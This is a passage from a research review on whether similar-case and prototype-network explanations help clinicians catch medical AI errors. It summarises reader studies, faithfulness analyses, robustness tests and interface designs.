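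One of the AI's errors shows how this could work. It mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so the four photographs showed the wrong food. As in the melanoma display, the examples all supported the AI's answer, but anyone who knows churros can see from the poor match that the answer is wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that similar plates protect people better than the AI's answer alone. Participants who saw only the answer got 68% right overall, but the paper doesn't report how they scored when the AI was wrong. So similar plates might have reduced over-reliance, or ingredient lists might have increased it. The researchers suspect that people followed the AI because the lists took too much effort to check.

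Their think-aloud study, with 11 people, found the opposite. Many participants said that pictures made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had pictures. Some didn't notice that the dish was different, and others felt that it was similar enough. A study of 11 people can't overturn the larger experiment, but their remarks suggest that people can look at a match without testing it.

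### The AI's record on similar cases

In the study by Chen and colleagues, examples helped for a different reason. The 26 participants were highly educated, and almost three-quarters often used machine learning or considered themselves experts in it. Half guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 from census facts such as age and occupation, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI that was right on ten.

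For half of these cases, they saw how much each fact or word contributed to the prediction. For the other half, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The program chose these two people only for their similarity, so the examples could contradict the AI.

In both tasks, participants got about 60% right on their own and 71% with examples, compared with 62.5% for the AI. With feature explanations, they got 61% in one task and 64% in the other. The improvement with examples was marginally significant in one task (p = 0.07) and significant in the other (p = 0.04). Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat these figures as exploratory.

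The published counts also make it possible to see when examples helped. Adding up both tasks gives 78 decisions in which people had examples and the AI was wrong:

| The AI's predictions for the two similar people | Decisions | Participant was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| One right, one wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |

Participants resisted the AI when they saw that it had been wrong about both similar people. Otherwise they were right only about a quarter of the time, hardly better than the 21% with feature explanations. The AI was never wrong about both similar people when it was right about the present case, so two errors were an unusually reliable warning in this small sample.

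This explains much of the apparent conflict with the melanoma display, because three melanomas chosen because the AI said "melanoma" don't show any of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who used only examples that the AI had classified correctly and found no advantage over feature explanations.

The warning doesn't require much knowledge of the subject either. The five participants who had done worst on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, which is encouraging, though they would have done better by always copying the AI's answers.

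Thinking aloud may have made participants more careful than usual, as Buçinca and colleagues suspect it did in their own interviews. The study also had no condition in which participants saw only the AI's answer, so it shows that these examples worked better than feature explanations, but not how much they added to the answer alone.

### From lay people to clinicians

A clinician has two advantages over most of these participants. She knows which features matter for a diagnosis, so she is more likely to reject a match that depends on colour or lighting. She can also supply the missing comparisons herself. A dermatologist who sees three melanomas on the screen may remember dozens of irregular moles that looked the same and turned out to be harmless.

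Expertise varies with the case, even in experiments with lay people. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had a lifetime of experience with food, and they caught many of the AI's errors. HIVE's participants had to judge unnamed birds and mostly couldn't. Similarly, a family doctor can probably catch many of an AI's errors about a common rash but may miss more of them with a rare lymphoma of the skin. AI errors also tend to fall on deceptive cases, such as a benign lesion that looks malignant, which may fool an expert too.

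Results from clinicians using other kinds of explanation suggest that training doesn't remove the problem. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. For 20 X-rays they saw only the AI's answer, and for the rest they also saw a heat map, a written explanation or both. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, regardless of whether the AI's answer was right.

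When the AI was wrong, explanations with more correct information did more harm. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, participants who saw a highly rated written explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong answer than those who saw no explanation. Poorly rated explanations, especially heat maps, helped participants notice that the AI was wrong. The study didn't test explanations that show similar cases, but a correctly labeled melanoma is also true information that can support a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, a visibly bad match should help a clinician notice the AI's error, as bad heat maps did.

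The clinicians' opinions were no more reliable than the lay people's. They liked written explanations best, although these led to the most over-reliance. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, when the two were equally accurate.

There is little direct evidence on how misleading cases affect clinicians. The chest X-ray experiment had no answer-only condition, and the physicians in the skin-disease experiment were seldom right at first, so wrong advice had few correct diagnoses to overturn. The percentages from lay people therefore can't be used to estimate clinicians' error rates. However, three labels chosen to match the AI's answer are no more informative to a dermatologist than to anyone else.

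Working conditions could make clinicians more or less easily persuaded than the participants in these studies. A doctor is responsible for her patient, so she has more reason to check a match than someone earning a few dollars online. But Kim and colleagues required participants to rate each ProtoPNet match, and Chen and colleagues required theirs to explain their thinking. Doctors don't have to do either, and at the end of a long shift, three convincing pictures may be enough for them to accept the answer.

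## Do the displayed cases show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose an AI calls a mole a melanoma, and the screen shows a photograph of a confirmed melanoma that looks much like it. If the AI reached its answer by comparing the two, a doctor can check the comparison, and a good match is some reason to believe the answer. If a separate program found the photograph afterwards, the match doesn't show why the AI answered "melanoma", which may have been because of the lighting. The doctor can still use the photograph to recall what melanomas look like, but not as a reason to trust the AI.

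An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed. Similar cases retrieved after the model answers are usually not very faithful explanations, because the model didn't use them. Some searches, such as those in the skin-disease experiments, use the model's internal description of the image. Their results reflect which images the model represents as alike, but don't show how it got from that description to a diagnosis. A prototype network computes its answer from similarities to its prototypes, so its explanations should be more faithful.

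### The claim of faithfulness by design

Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification", unlike explanations fitted to a finished network. Barnett and colleagues claim "perfect fidelity" for their EEG network because each prediction follows the same steps as its explanation. They object that methods that explain a finished network only approximate its reasoning, and that two such methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Prototype networks avoid that problem because they have only one set of similarity scores, and the answer depends on it.

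But "perfect fidelity" fairly describes only the arithmetic in the network's last steps, and is too strong for the explanation as a whole. As Barnett and colleagues concede, the clinician still has to guess why the network rated two recordings as similar. The reason could be their rhythm or electrical interference.

### Are the displayed prototypes enough to explain the answer?

A network can have thousands of prototypes, while a screen has room for only a few. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

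| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, bird A | Similarity, bird B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Total for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

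If the screen displays only the most similar prototype, both birds get the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. But the network classifies bird A as a royal penguin and bird B as an emperor penguin, because bird B also matches two emperor prototypes that are not displayed.

Soria and colleagues then trained real networks of this type and measured how many prototypes are needed to determine the answer. Their program lists the prototypes from most to least similar and stops when the remaining ones could not change the answer, given that none of them can score higher than the last one listed. The list averaged 239 prototypes for photographs of birds and 25 for photographs of cars, whereas ProtoPNet usually displays ten.

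This is a severe standard, because it allows for combinations of scores that real photographs may never produce. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* applied a milder one, deleting all but the ten most similar prototypes and counting how often the network still gave the same answer. ProtoPNet usually did, although its ten prototypes seldom rule out a different answer. ProtoPool, a later network in which several species share a prototype, did so only 12% of the time. Developers can reduce the problem by making the network depend on fewer prototypes, as Nicolson and colleagues did with their gestational-age model.

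Wrong answers needed longer lists of prototypes than right ones, with 141 compared to 12 on the car photographs. Soria and colleagues suggest that a longer list could indicate greater uncertainty. This warning might be useful to clinicians, although an ordinary confidence score may already provide it.

### Does the box mark the part of the image that mattered?

ProtoPNet outlines the patch of the image that best matches each prototype. The similarity score is part of the network's computation, but the software draws the outline afterwards by stretching a coarse grid of scores over the image and boxing the area with the highest values. Each cell of that grid also depends on pixels well outside its own square, because the network's earlier layers combine information from neighbouring areas.

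Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each bird photograph in a test set, they took the most similar prototype and the box that ProtoPNet drew for it. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, using a program that searched for the changes that would lower the similarity score most. These changes could not have affected the score if it depended only on the boxed area.

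| | Ordinary training | Training with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the top prototype's similarity | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on the original photographs | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on the altered photographs | 68.2% | 74.0% |

With ordinary training, the score fell by almost a quarter, which shows that the box leaves out part of what the network used. On a chest X-ray, the box could surround a nodule while the score also depended on a marker in the corner of the film. Ordinary differences in background would probably have less effect, because the program searched for the most damaging changes.

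To fix this, the researchers trained the network on two versions of each photograph, one complete and one with everything outside the marked area blanked out, and penalized it if the two sets of scores differed. They also covered random parts of the training photographs. The penalty lengthened training by about 40%, but the network lost no accuracy on the original photographs. On cars, the fall in similarity shrank from 28.4% to 1.3%.

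An inaccurate box can also make a good network look biased, because it can include background that the network hardly used. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that other methods of tracing a score back to the image marked the relevant area more faithfully than the boxes of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The irrelevant boxes that the sonographers complained about may therefore have resulted from how the boxes were drawn, from the model or from both. *ProtoMask* (2025) is designed to prevent such drawing errors by first dividing the image into meaningful regions and then restricting each prototype's marking to one of them.

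### Does the network's similarity match what people see?

Even a well-placed box helps little if the network's measure of similarity differs from the clinician's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a prototype explanation makes sense only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person does. They tested both directions with ProtoPNet and bird photographs.

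In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues altered each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, too little for people to notice, to try to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph before the change. Afterward, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the right species. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each. They could move at least one of the five matches in 99.5% of the photographs with one version of the network and in 93.0% with another.

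Nobody is likely to add such carefully designed noise to a hospital scan. The problem in the other experiment is more worrying because it could happen by accident. The researchers heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as a computer does to save storage space, and left the rest alone. People can barely see the difference. Three versions of the network classified 80% to 82% of the test photographs correctly when these were compressed in the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% when they were left uncompressed.

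The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression. Their explanations still displayed plausible pairs of bird parts, and nothing in them indicated that the compression had raised the scores. A medical network could make the same mistake if, for instance, most of its pneumonia images came from a portable scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the noise typical of ultrasound and magnetic resonance images would cause similar problems. They also warn that such flaws will be harder to notice in medical images than in pictures of birds.

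The two experiments expose different weaknesses. When the network matched a head to a stomach, the display accurately showed the absurd comparison, so a person could see that something was wrong. With the compressed photographs, the display looked sensible but did not show the reason for the score, a problem that a clinician is much less likely to notice.

The remedies for these problems only partly worked. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of the first experiment from 99.5% to 34.0% with one version of the network and from 93.0% to 27.0% with the other. But accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points in both, too large a loss for medical use. For the compression problem, the researchers compressed a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species. Accuracy on the originals rose to between 76% and 78%, and the similarity scores became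 steadier but still varied. This remedy takes little effort, but a developer has to know about the misleading trace beforehand.

Crowd workers often failed to see the similarities the network found, even in unaltered photographs. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* tested seven methods by showing workers prototypes next to the regions each method had matched to them in new photographs of birds, cars and animals such as dogs and cats. Each screen had two such pairs, and the workers could accept either, both or neither. They accepted 40% of ProtoPNet's pairs and 43% of the best method's. When they judged the prototypes on their own, they accepted 66% of ProtoPNet's as showing a relevant part of the object.

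The same workers predicted ProtoPNet's answer from its explanation 96% of the time. However, each prototype came with a code number for its class and a confidence figure, so a worker could choose the most frequent number without comparing any pictures. The result suggests that people can follow how the prototypes add up, which is the part of the network its designers made transparent, but it isn't evidence that they can judge how well the pictures match.

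A network can be accurate even when its matches look poor, because it only has to place a photograph closer to the prototypes of the correct class than to those of other classes. Even the closest prototype may be far from the photograph. One network in the study correctly identified about 88% of animal photographs with only seven prototypes, one per class, although the matching regions barely looked alike.

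The workers were not clinicians, and the study doesn't report how often they would have accepted matches chosen by a person. Clinicians may see a real resemblance that a lay person would miss. Researchers would have to show clinicians medical cases to find out.

### Medical prototype networks

Most checks of medical prototypes rely on labels or known features. Barnett and colleagues took each test recording's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many shared its majority expert label. Their network had more matches than the black-box network in every class, though in its worst class only 31% of the neighbours matched. This is useful evidence that the network groups recordings sensibly, but two recordings with the same label can still look different.

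*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) evaluated three prototype networks on mammograms. The networks classified about as well as black-box models and were better at finding the regions of interest. But the paper warns that a network with poor prototypes is no better than a black box. It criticises earlier work on mammograms for judging prototypes by a few hand-picked examples, and proposes measuring prototype quality against medical knowledge instead.

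*FunnyNodules* (2025) is a customisable medical dataset that can be used to test whether a network has matched cases for the right reason. Researchers know the true value of each attribute in the dataset, such as how spiky a nodule's edge is. Some newer networks learn a separate prototype for each attribute, so researchers can check whether the chosen prototype has the right value. A clinician could then read that two nodules match in their spiky edges instead of having to guess. That would address the limit that Barnett and colleagues concede, provided the network's measure of spikiness actually depends on how spiky the edge is.

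The best test of matches with clinicians comes from epilepsy. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, from a September 2025 conference) describes a network for detecting brief abnormal discharges between seizures. These discharges are an important sign of epilepsy but are hard to recognise. Eight specialists labelled all the one-second recordings in the dataset and disagreed on about 81% of them.

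The network is first trained as an ordinary prototype network. The researchers then replace its prototypes with all 12,411 training recordings. To classify a new recording, the network finds the ten most similar training recordings and gives the average of the specialists' votes on them as its answer, such as 80% "yes". A screen that displayed all ten would show everything that went into the average.

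The researchers also made the similarity easier to interpret. Part of it comes from the signal's range, variance and mix of frequencies, though the rest still comes from learned features that nobody can name. The network also compares the recordings channel by channel, each channel being the signal from one position on the head, and can display which channels counted most.

Four neurologists and one doctor in specialist EEG training then ranked four candidate matches by similarity for each of 100 recordings with clear discharges, without knowing where each candidate came from.

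| Source of the candidate | Ranked most similar |
|---|---|
| New network | 47.4% |
| Deep kNN, another nearest-neighbour method | 37.0% |
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4% |
| Ordinary prototype network | 5.2% |

The ordinary prototype network's best match came first only half as often as a recording picked at random from those with the same label. The network was still 80.2% accurate, only a point below the new one. It had fewer recordings to choose from, but that can't fully explain why its matches did worse than random ones. This is the clearest medical evidence that a prototype network can classify well even when its measure of similarity differs from an expert's.

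Accuracy also did not show which version of the new network had the better matches. When Tang and colleagues removed the channel weights and the three signal properties, accuracy stayed at about 81%. They report that the matches became much worse, but they support this with example pictures, and the experts ranked only the complete version.

### Have clinicians tested the remedies?

No reader study appears to have tested whether any of these remedies improves clinicians' decisions. Sacha et al. and Hoffmann et al. evaluated their training methods on photographs of birds or cars, without human participants. The experts in the epilepsy study ranked matches but made no diagnoses. They also saw only recordings in which at least six of the eight specialists had found a discharge, so the study can't show whether the matches would help with doubtful cases or reveal a wrong answer.

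Displaying whole cases instead of patches avoids misplaced boxes. Clinicians in the earlier EEG study worked with whole recordings, but the study didn't compare whole recordings with patches. A whole recording also leaves the clinician to find the relevant feature, which may be harder for a nurse than for a neurologist.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how much faithful explanations help clinicians. All the clinicians would see the same answers from one network. Half would also see the cases the network had actually used, and the other half would see random cases with the same diagnosis. If both groups did equally well, any benefit would come from seeing examples of the disease rather than from seeing how the network reached its answer.

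### Faithful explanations can mislead, and unfaithful ones can help

A faithful explanation can mislead if the network's reason is bad. For example, a prototype network might call a harmless mole a melanoma because of its uneven edge. The display may correctly mark the edge and still persuade a doctor who also thinks uneven edges mean melanoma.

An unfaithful explanation can still lead someone to the right answer. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people rejected more of the AI's errors when they saw photographs of similar plates than when they saw ingredient lists. The AI was simulated, so the photographs couldn't show how it had reached its answers.

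Faithfulness matters most to people evaluating the model itself. A hospital that wants to know whether a network relies on traces of a particular scanner will learn little from cases that played no part in its answers. A doctor with one patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, and a similar case with a reliable label can help her find it even if the model never used that case. But she would be mistaken to take the case as evidence that the model's answer had a sound basis.

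## Can cases be presented so that clinicians check the AI rather than defer to it?

A similar case can expose an AI's mistake only if the clinician compares it with her patient. Most of the displays described so far leave that comparison to her, but some researchers have built the task around it. They ask clinicians to check the patient against labelled images, to decide from cases without an AI answer, to adjust the search for similar cases, or to commit to a diagnosis before any advice appears. Few of these designs have been tested well with clinicians, and the tests have seldom included enough wrong advice to show whether clinicians caught it.

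### Comparing the patient with labelled images

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a simple form of checking. If the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, the program displays four X-rays that other physicians have identified as showing collapsed lungs. It picks them as standard examples of the diagnosis, not for their resemblance to this patient's X-ray. The physician recalls what a collapsed lung looks like and judges whether her patient's X-ray matches. The "two factors" are the AI retrieving the right images and the physician connecting them with the patient, so the physician should catch a wrong diagnosis at the second step.

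The experiment included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 X-rays online, three under each of four conditions, and chose from 14 possible diagnoses. The researchers picked the X-rays so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them.

| Assistance | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Answer only | 64% | 27% |
| Answer with optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
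| Answer with four labelled X-rays | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians were five points more accurate with the labelled X-rays than with the AI's answer alone. Each of the two accuracy figures is based on about 138 decisions, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 points worse to 16 points better. When the AI was wrong, physicians did equally well with and without the labelled X-rays, although a method of checking ought to help most in those cases. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the method's overall accuracy, but that figure covers only the X-rays that the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, physicians were right about 55% of the time with the labelled images and 52% with the answer alone. They would have been right 67% of the time if they had accepted every AI answer.

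In the study, the labelled images helped physicians when the AI's advice was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The wrong-advice figures have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, because they come from only about 69 decisions per condition. If the images do no harm, they are worth showing whatever the AI's accuracy. But if they lower physicians' accuracy by 10 points when the advice is wrong, they give a net benefit only when the AI is right more than 67% of the time, and this AI was right exactly that often.

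Wrong advice also could not have lowered physicians' accuracy much, because without the AI they correctly diagnosed only 24% of the X-rays it got wrong. As in the skin-disease experiments, accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether they resisted wrong advice. Solomon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI errs.

Radiologists seemed to benefit more than other physicians from seeing labelled images instead of a heat map. When the AI was right, radiologists scored about 65% with the images, 60% with the AI's answer alone and 50% with the heat map. The other physicians did about as well with either kind of explanation. The researchers put more emphasis on the results for physicians who were unsure. Of the answers given with low confidence, about 30% were right with the labelled images and 15% with the AI's answer alone. But physicians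 rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the images may have changed which answers were rated low-confidence.

The researchers did not measure time. In the ChestAId experiment, physicians took about four seconds longer when advice came with a single prototypical X-ray than when it came with a box, and four images would probably take even longer.

The design also doesn't require physicians to do the comparison. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 lay people whether to rely on an AI's fact-checks, and let them open the documents behind each one. People used the documents to check the AI, but less often when it also supplied a written explanation. If clinicians behave the same way, a fluent paragraph next to the images could discourage them from looking closely.

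### Deciding from cases without an AI answer

If clinicians never see the AI's answer, they can't defer to it. In *Never tell me the odds*, the vertebral-fracture experiment described earlier, Cabitza and colleagues replaced the AI's answer with what they call "pro-hoc" explanations. An orthopaedist first decided whether an X-ray showed a fracture. The program then retrieved the two most similar X-rays whose label matched her answer and the most similar one with the opposite label, and she decided again. The third X-ray was meant to make her consider that she might be wrong.

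The 16 orthopaedists made 288 decisions and changed their minds in only 16 of them:

| First decision | Final decision | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

The net gain is only six correct decisions. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen about one time in five. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 6,000 decisions to establish such a small improvement.

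Physicians in this experiment had no wrong advice to reject, but the cases could still reinforce their own mistakes. They always saw two cases that supported their initial answer and one that contradicted it, whatever the patient had. The labels therefore gave them no new information, as with the three melanomas chosen to match an AI's diagnosis, and only the closeness of each match could help. The orthopaedists corrected 18% of their initial errors and abandoned 2% of their initially correct answers.

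The closest match was sometimes misleading. One patient's fracture was hard to see on a plain X-ray, and the most similar X-rays in the archive had no fracture. The cases seemed more useful when the program found another patient with the same hard-to-spot break at the front upper corner of a vertebra. The six less experienced orthopaedists rated the cases as more useful than the ten specialists did, but six of the specialists improved and none of the less experienced group did. They had started higher than the specialists, at 83% against 76%, so they had less room to improve.

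Hiding the AI's answer keeps clinicians from copying its mistakes, but they also lose its help when it is right. That loss can be large, since the AI's answer alone cut clinicians' error by a third in the gestational-age study. A hospital would therefore have most reason to hide the answer when its AI is no more accurate than its doctors, or when it worries that they will lose their skills.

### Steering the search

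Two images can look alike in ways that don't matter for the diagnosis, and often only the clinician can tell. A pathologist grading prostate cancer may care about the shape of the glands, while the search program has matched the tissue around them. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) describe SMILY, a search tool they built to let pathologists correct such mismatches. A neural network turns the patient's image into a list of 128 numbers, and the program shows about 15 images whose lists are closest to it, along with their diagnoses. The pathologist can then refine the search by cropping the image to the part that matters, picking out useful results and asking for more like them, or moving a slider for a feature such as fused glands.

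The slider works by shifting the list of numbers before the next search:

$$q' = q + \alpha\, v_c$$

Here $q$ is the list for the patient's image, $\alpha$ is the slider's setting, and $v_c$ is the direction in which the lists change as the feature becomes more prominent. The researchers found each direction by training a simple classifier to separate images with the feature from images without it. About 20 labelled images gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

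Twelve pathologists then read six prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with a plain list of similar images. Neither version gave an AI diagnosis. On seven-point scales, the pathologists rated SMILY's images more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and the system more capable (6.0 against 4.7), and all twelve preferred SMILY. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.55).

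Cai and colleagues write that the tool raised trust without a loss of accuracy, but 36 readings with each version were too few to detect a moderate loss or gain. They also chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, which makes it harder to tell which readings were right. It is therefore unclear whether the increase in trust was deserved.

Some of the pathologists did use the tool to check the search. When the results were unexpected, they cropped out the feature they suspected of misleading the search and ran it again to find out whether the mistake was the program's or their own. This is closer to real checking than anything clinicians could do with a fixed set of pictures.

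They also felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they favoured. Cai and colleagues warn that this could lead to confirmation bias, though they found no sign that it harmed decisions. The risk is greatest when pathologists ask for more images like the ones they picked. The program then searches with the average of the chosen images' lists and ignores the patient's own image. A pathologist who suspects a grade 4 cancer and picks two grade 4 examples will probably get more grade 4 images, whatever her patient has.

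Steering also takes time. Each round of picking examples took a median of 86 seconds and each slider adjustment 15 seconds. That may be acceptable for a difficult biopsy, when the pathologist would otherwise consult a textbook or a colleague, but probably not for every slide.

### Seeing cases for and against each diagnosis

The pathologists who helped design SMILY also wanted to see the closest images from alternative diagnoses. One called this a safety net for the question "what else could this look like?" The tool lets them group the results by diagnosis.

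In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) made a general proposal of the same kind, which he calls "evaluative AI". The clinician picks a diagnosis, the program gives the evidence for and against it, and she can then ask about another. The program need not recommend anything. In Miller's example, the program narrows seven possible skin conditions down to three. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. Miller says the evidence could also take the form of similar past cases.

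This would fix the main fault of the melanoma display described earlier. The doctor would see the closest moles beside the three melanomas and learn that a harmless mole matches at least as well.

*Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, 2024) describes an interface of this type for thyroid disease. The user chooses a diagnosis and sees three similar examples of it, plus three examples of each of the two alternatives. In the illustration, the patient's level of TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is 0.1. Two of the examples with an underactive thyroid have levels of 8.0 and 6.2, while their other values are close to the patient's, so a doctor can see at once that TSH separates the diagnoses.

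Cabitza and colleagues ran the closest clinical test of showing cases for and against a diagnosis. It covered only two possible answers and showed twice as many cases for the physician's first answer as for the alternative, so it did not test a balanced display. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a tool that gives evidence for and against several skin-cancer diagnoses, but the evidence is visual features, not past patients.

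Lay people have tried the general idea in a controlled experiment. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. The program scored how strongly each feature $x$ of the house, such as its age, supported each price range $h$:

$$\text{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not } h)}$$

This "weight of evidence" is positive when the feature supports $h$, negative when the feature counts against $h$, and zero when the feature is equally likely whether or not $h$ is true. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The second group made more accurate decisions and over-relied less on the AI, but under-relied on it slightly more.

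The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to cases. The AI in this experiment made its prediction by adding up the same scores, so a participant could work out its answer by finding the price range with the most support. A doctor looking at nine past patients has no such total and must judge for herself how closely they resemble her own patient.

Clinicians may also dislike the extra work. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians appreciated being able to compare the outcomes of alternative treatments, but rated decisions about patients as harder than when they had no AI. Experts in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) gave low scores to explanations that ruled out other diagnoses, although participants often ruled out alternatives in their own explanations. Miller accepts that his approach will take more effort,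 and recommends it for important decisions that leave time to explore the options.

### Committing to an answer first

An easier change is to keep the AI's answer but make people think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 lay people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals and explained its suggestions with figures for carbohydrates and flavour, not with similar meals.

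Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing".

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
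| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of right answers by 19 points, more than tripling it, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%.

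On those figures, cognitive forcing leads to more correct answers overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would lose 4.5 correct answers per hundred cases and gain 1.9. To justify using it then, a hospital would have to consider accepting wrong advice more than twice as harmful as failing to accept right advice.

Participants rated the systems with cognitive forcing slightly lower on trust (3.72 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) and willingness to use them (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be chance. They found these systems significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Across participants, though, those who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better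 than waiting.

Experts may react differently to judging first. Le and colleagues cite studies of X-ray reading in which experts who did so relied less on the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the skin-disease experiments, which did use similar images, asking for a diagnosis first made no clear difference to average accuracy. The extra step takes little time when the clinician has to examine the image anyway, but hospitals can't assume it will improve her final answer.

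### Training and repeated use

A clinician who uses a display for the first time may study every picture. After 500 patients she may have stopped looking, or she may have learned that a poor match often means a wrong answer. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how to separate the first reaction from the later change. They write the overall effect of a tool at time $t$ as a sum:

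$$\tau_t=\delta_t+\Delta_t$$

The immediate effect, $\delta_t$, compares a clinician who gets the tool for the first time at $t$ with one who has never had it. The habituation effect, $\Delta_t$, compares a clinician who has had the tool all along with one who has just received it.

Suppose radiologists get 70% of scans right without similar cases, 78% on the first day with them and 73% after six months, and nothing else changes over that time. The immediate benefit is 8 percentage points, but habituation reduces it by 5, leaving a lasting benefit of 3. A single-session study would report a benefit of about 8 points and so overestimate the lasting benefit. Such a study could also underestimate it if clinicians need practice with an unfamiliar display, as those in the gestational-age study may have.

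In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, each physician had labelled X-rays to help with only three patients, so the results reflect little more than first impressions. Each physician also moved between the four kinds of assistance from one X-ray to the next. Wang and Baiocchi show that such mixing biases the estimate of a tool's overall effect if earlier assisted cases change how people decide later ones. They propose that some clinicians use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at staggered times. Having some clinicians stop would also show whether they had learned anything from the cases, which the EEG study was too small to settle. The design needs more clinicians for the same precision, a serious obstacle when many studies in the field have about ten. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt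 with repeated exposure.

Training could speed up the useful kind of adaptation. Miller cites research showing that many cognitive biases weakened when people could practise a task and get feedback. But the lay people who chose insulin doses in the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues had practised with feedback, and the examples still made them follow the advice more often. A course for clinicians might work better if it included patients whom the AI had misdiagnosed and showed the matches for each one. In ordinary work, feedback on such errors comes late or not at all, because a biopsy takes days and nobody may ever discover a missed fracture.

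None of the case-based experiments described so far followed clinicians using a tool for months, but interviews in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* suggest what might happen. Clinicians facing straightforward decisions wanted information from an AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor with that attitude may glance at three matching cases, feel reassured and move on, and compare them carefully only when a patient puzzles her.

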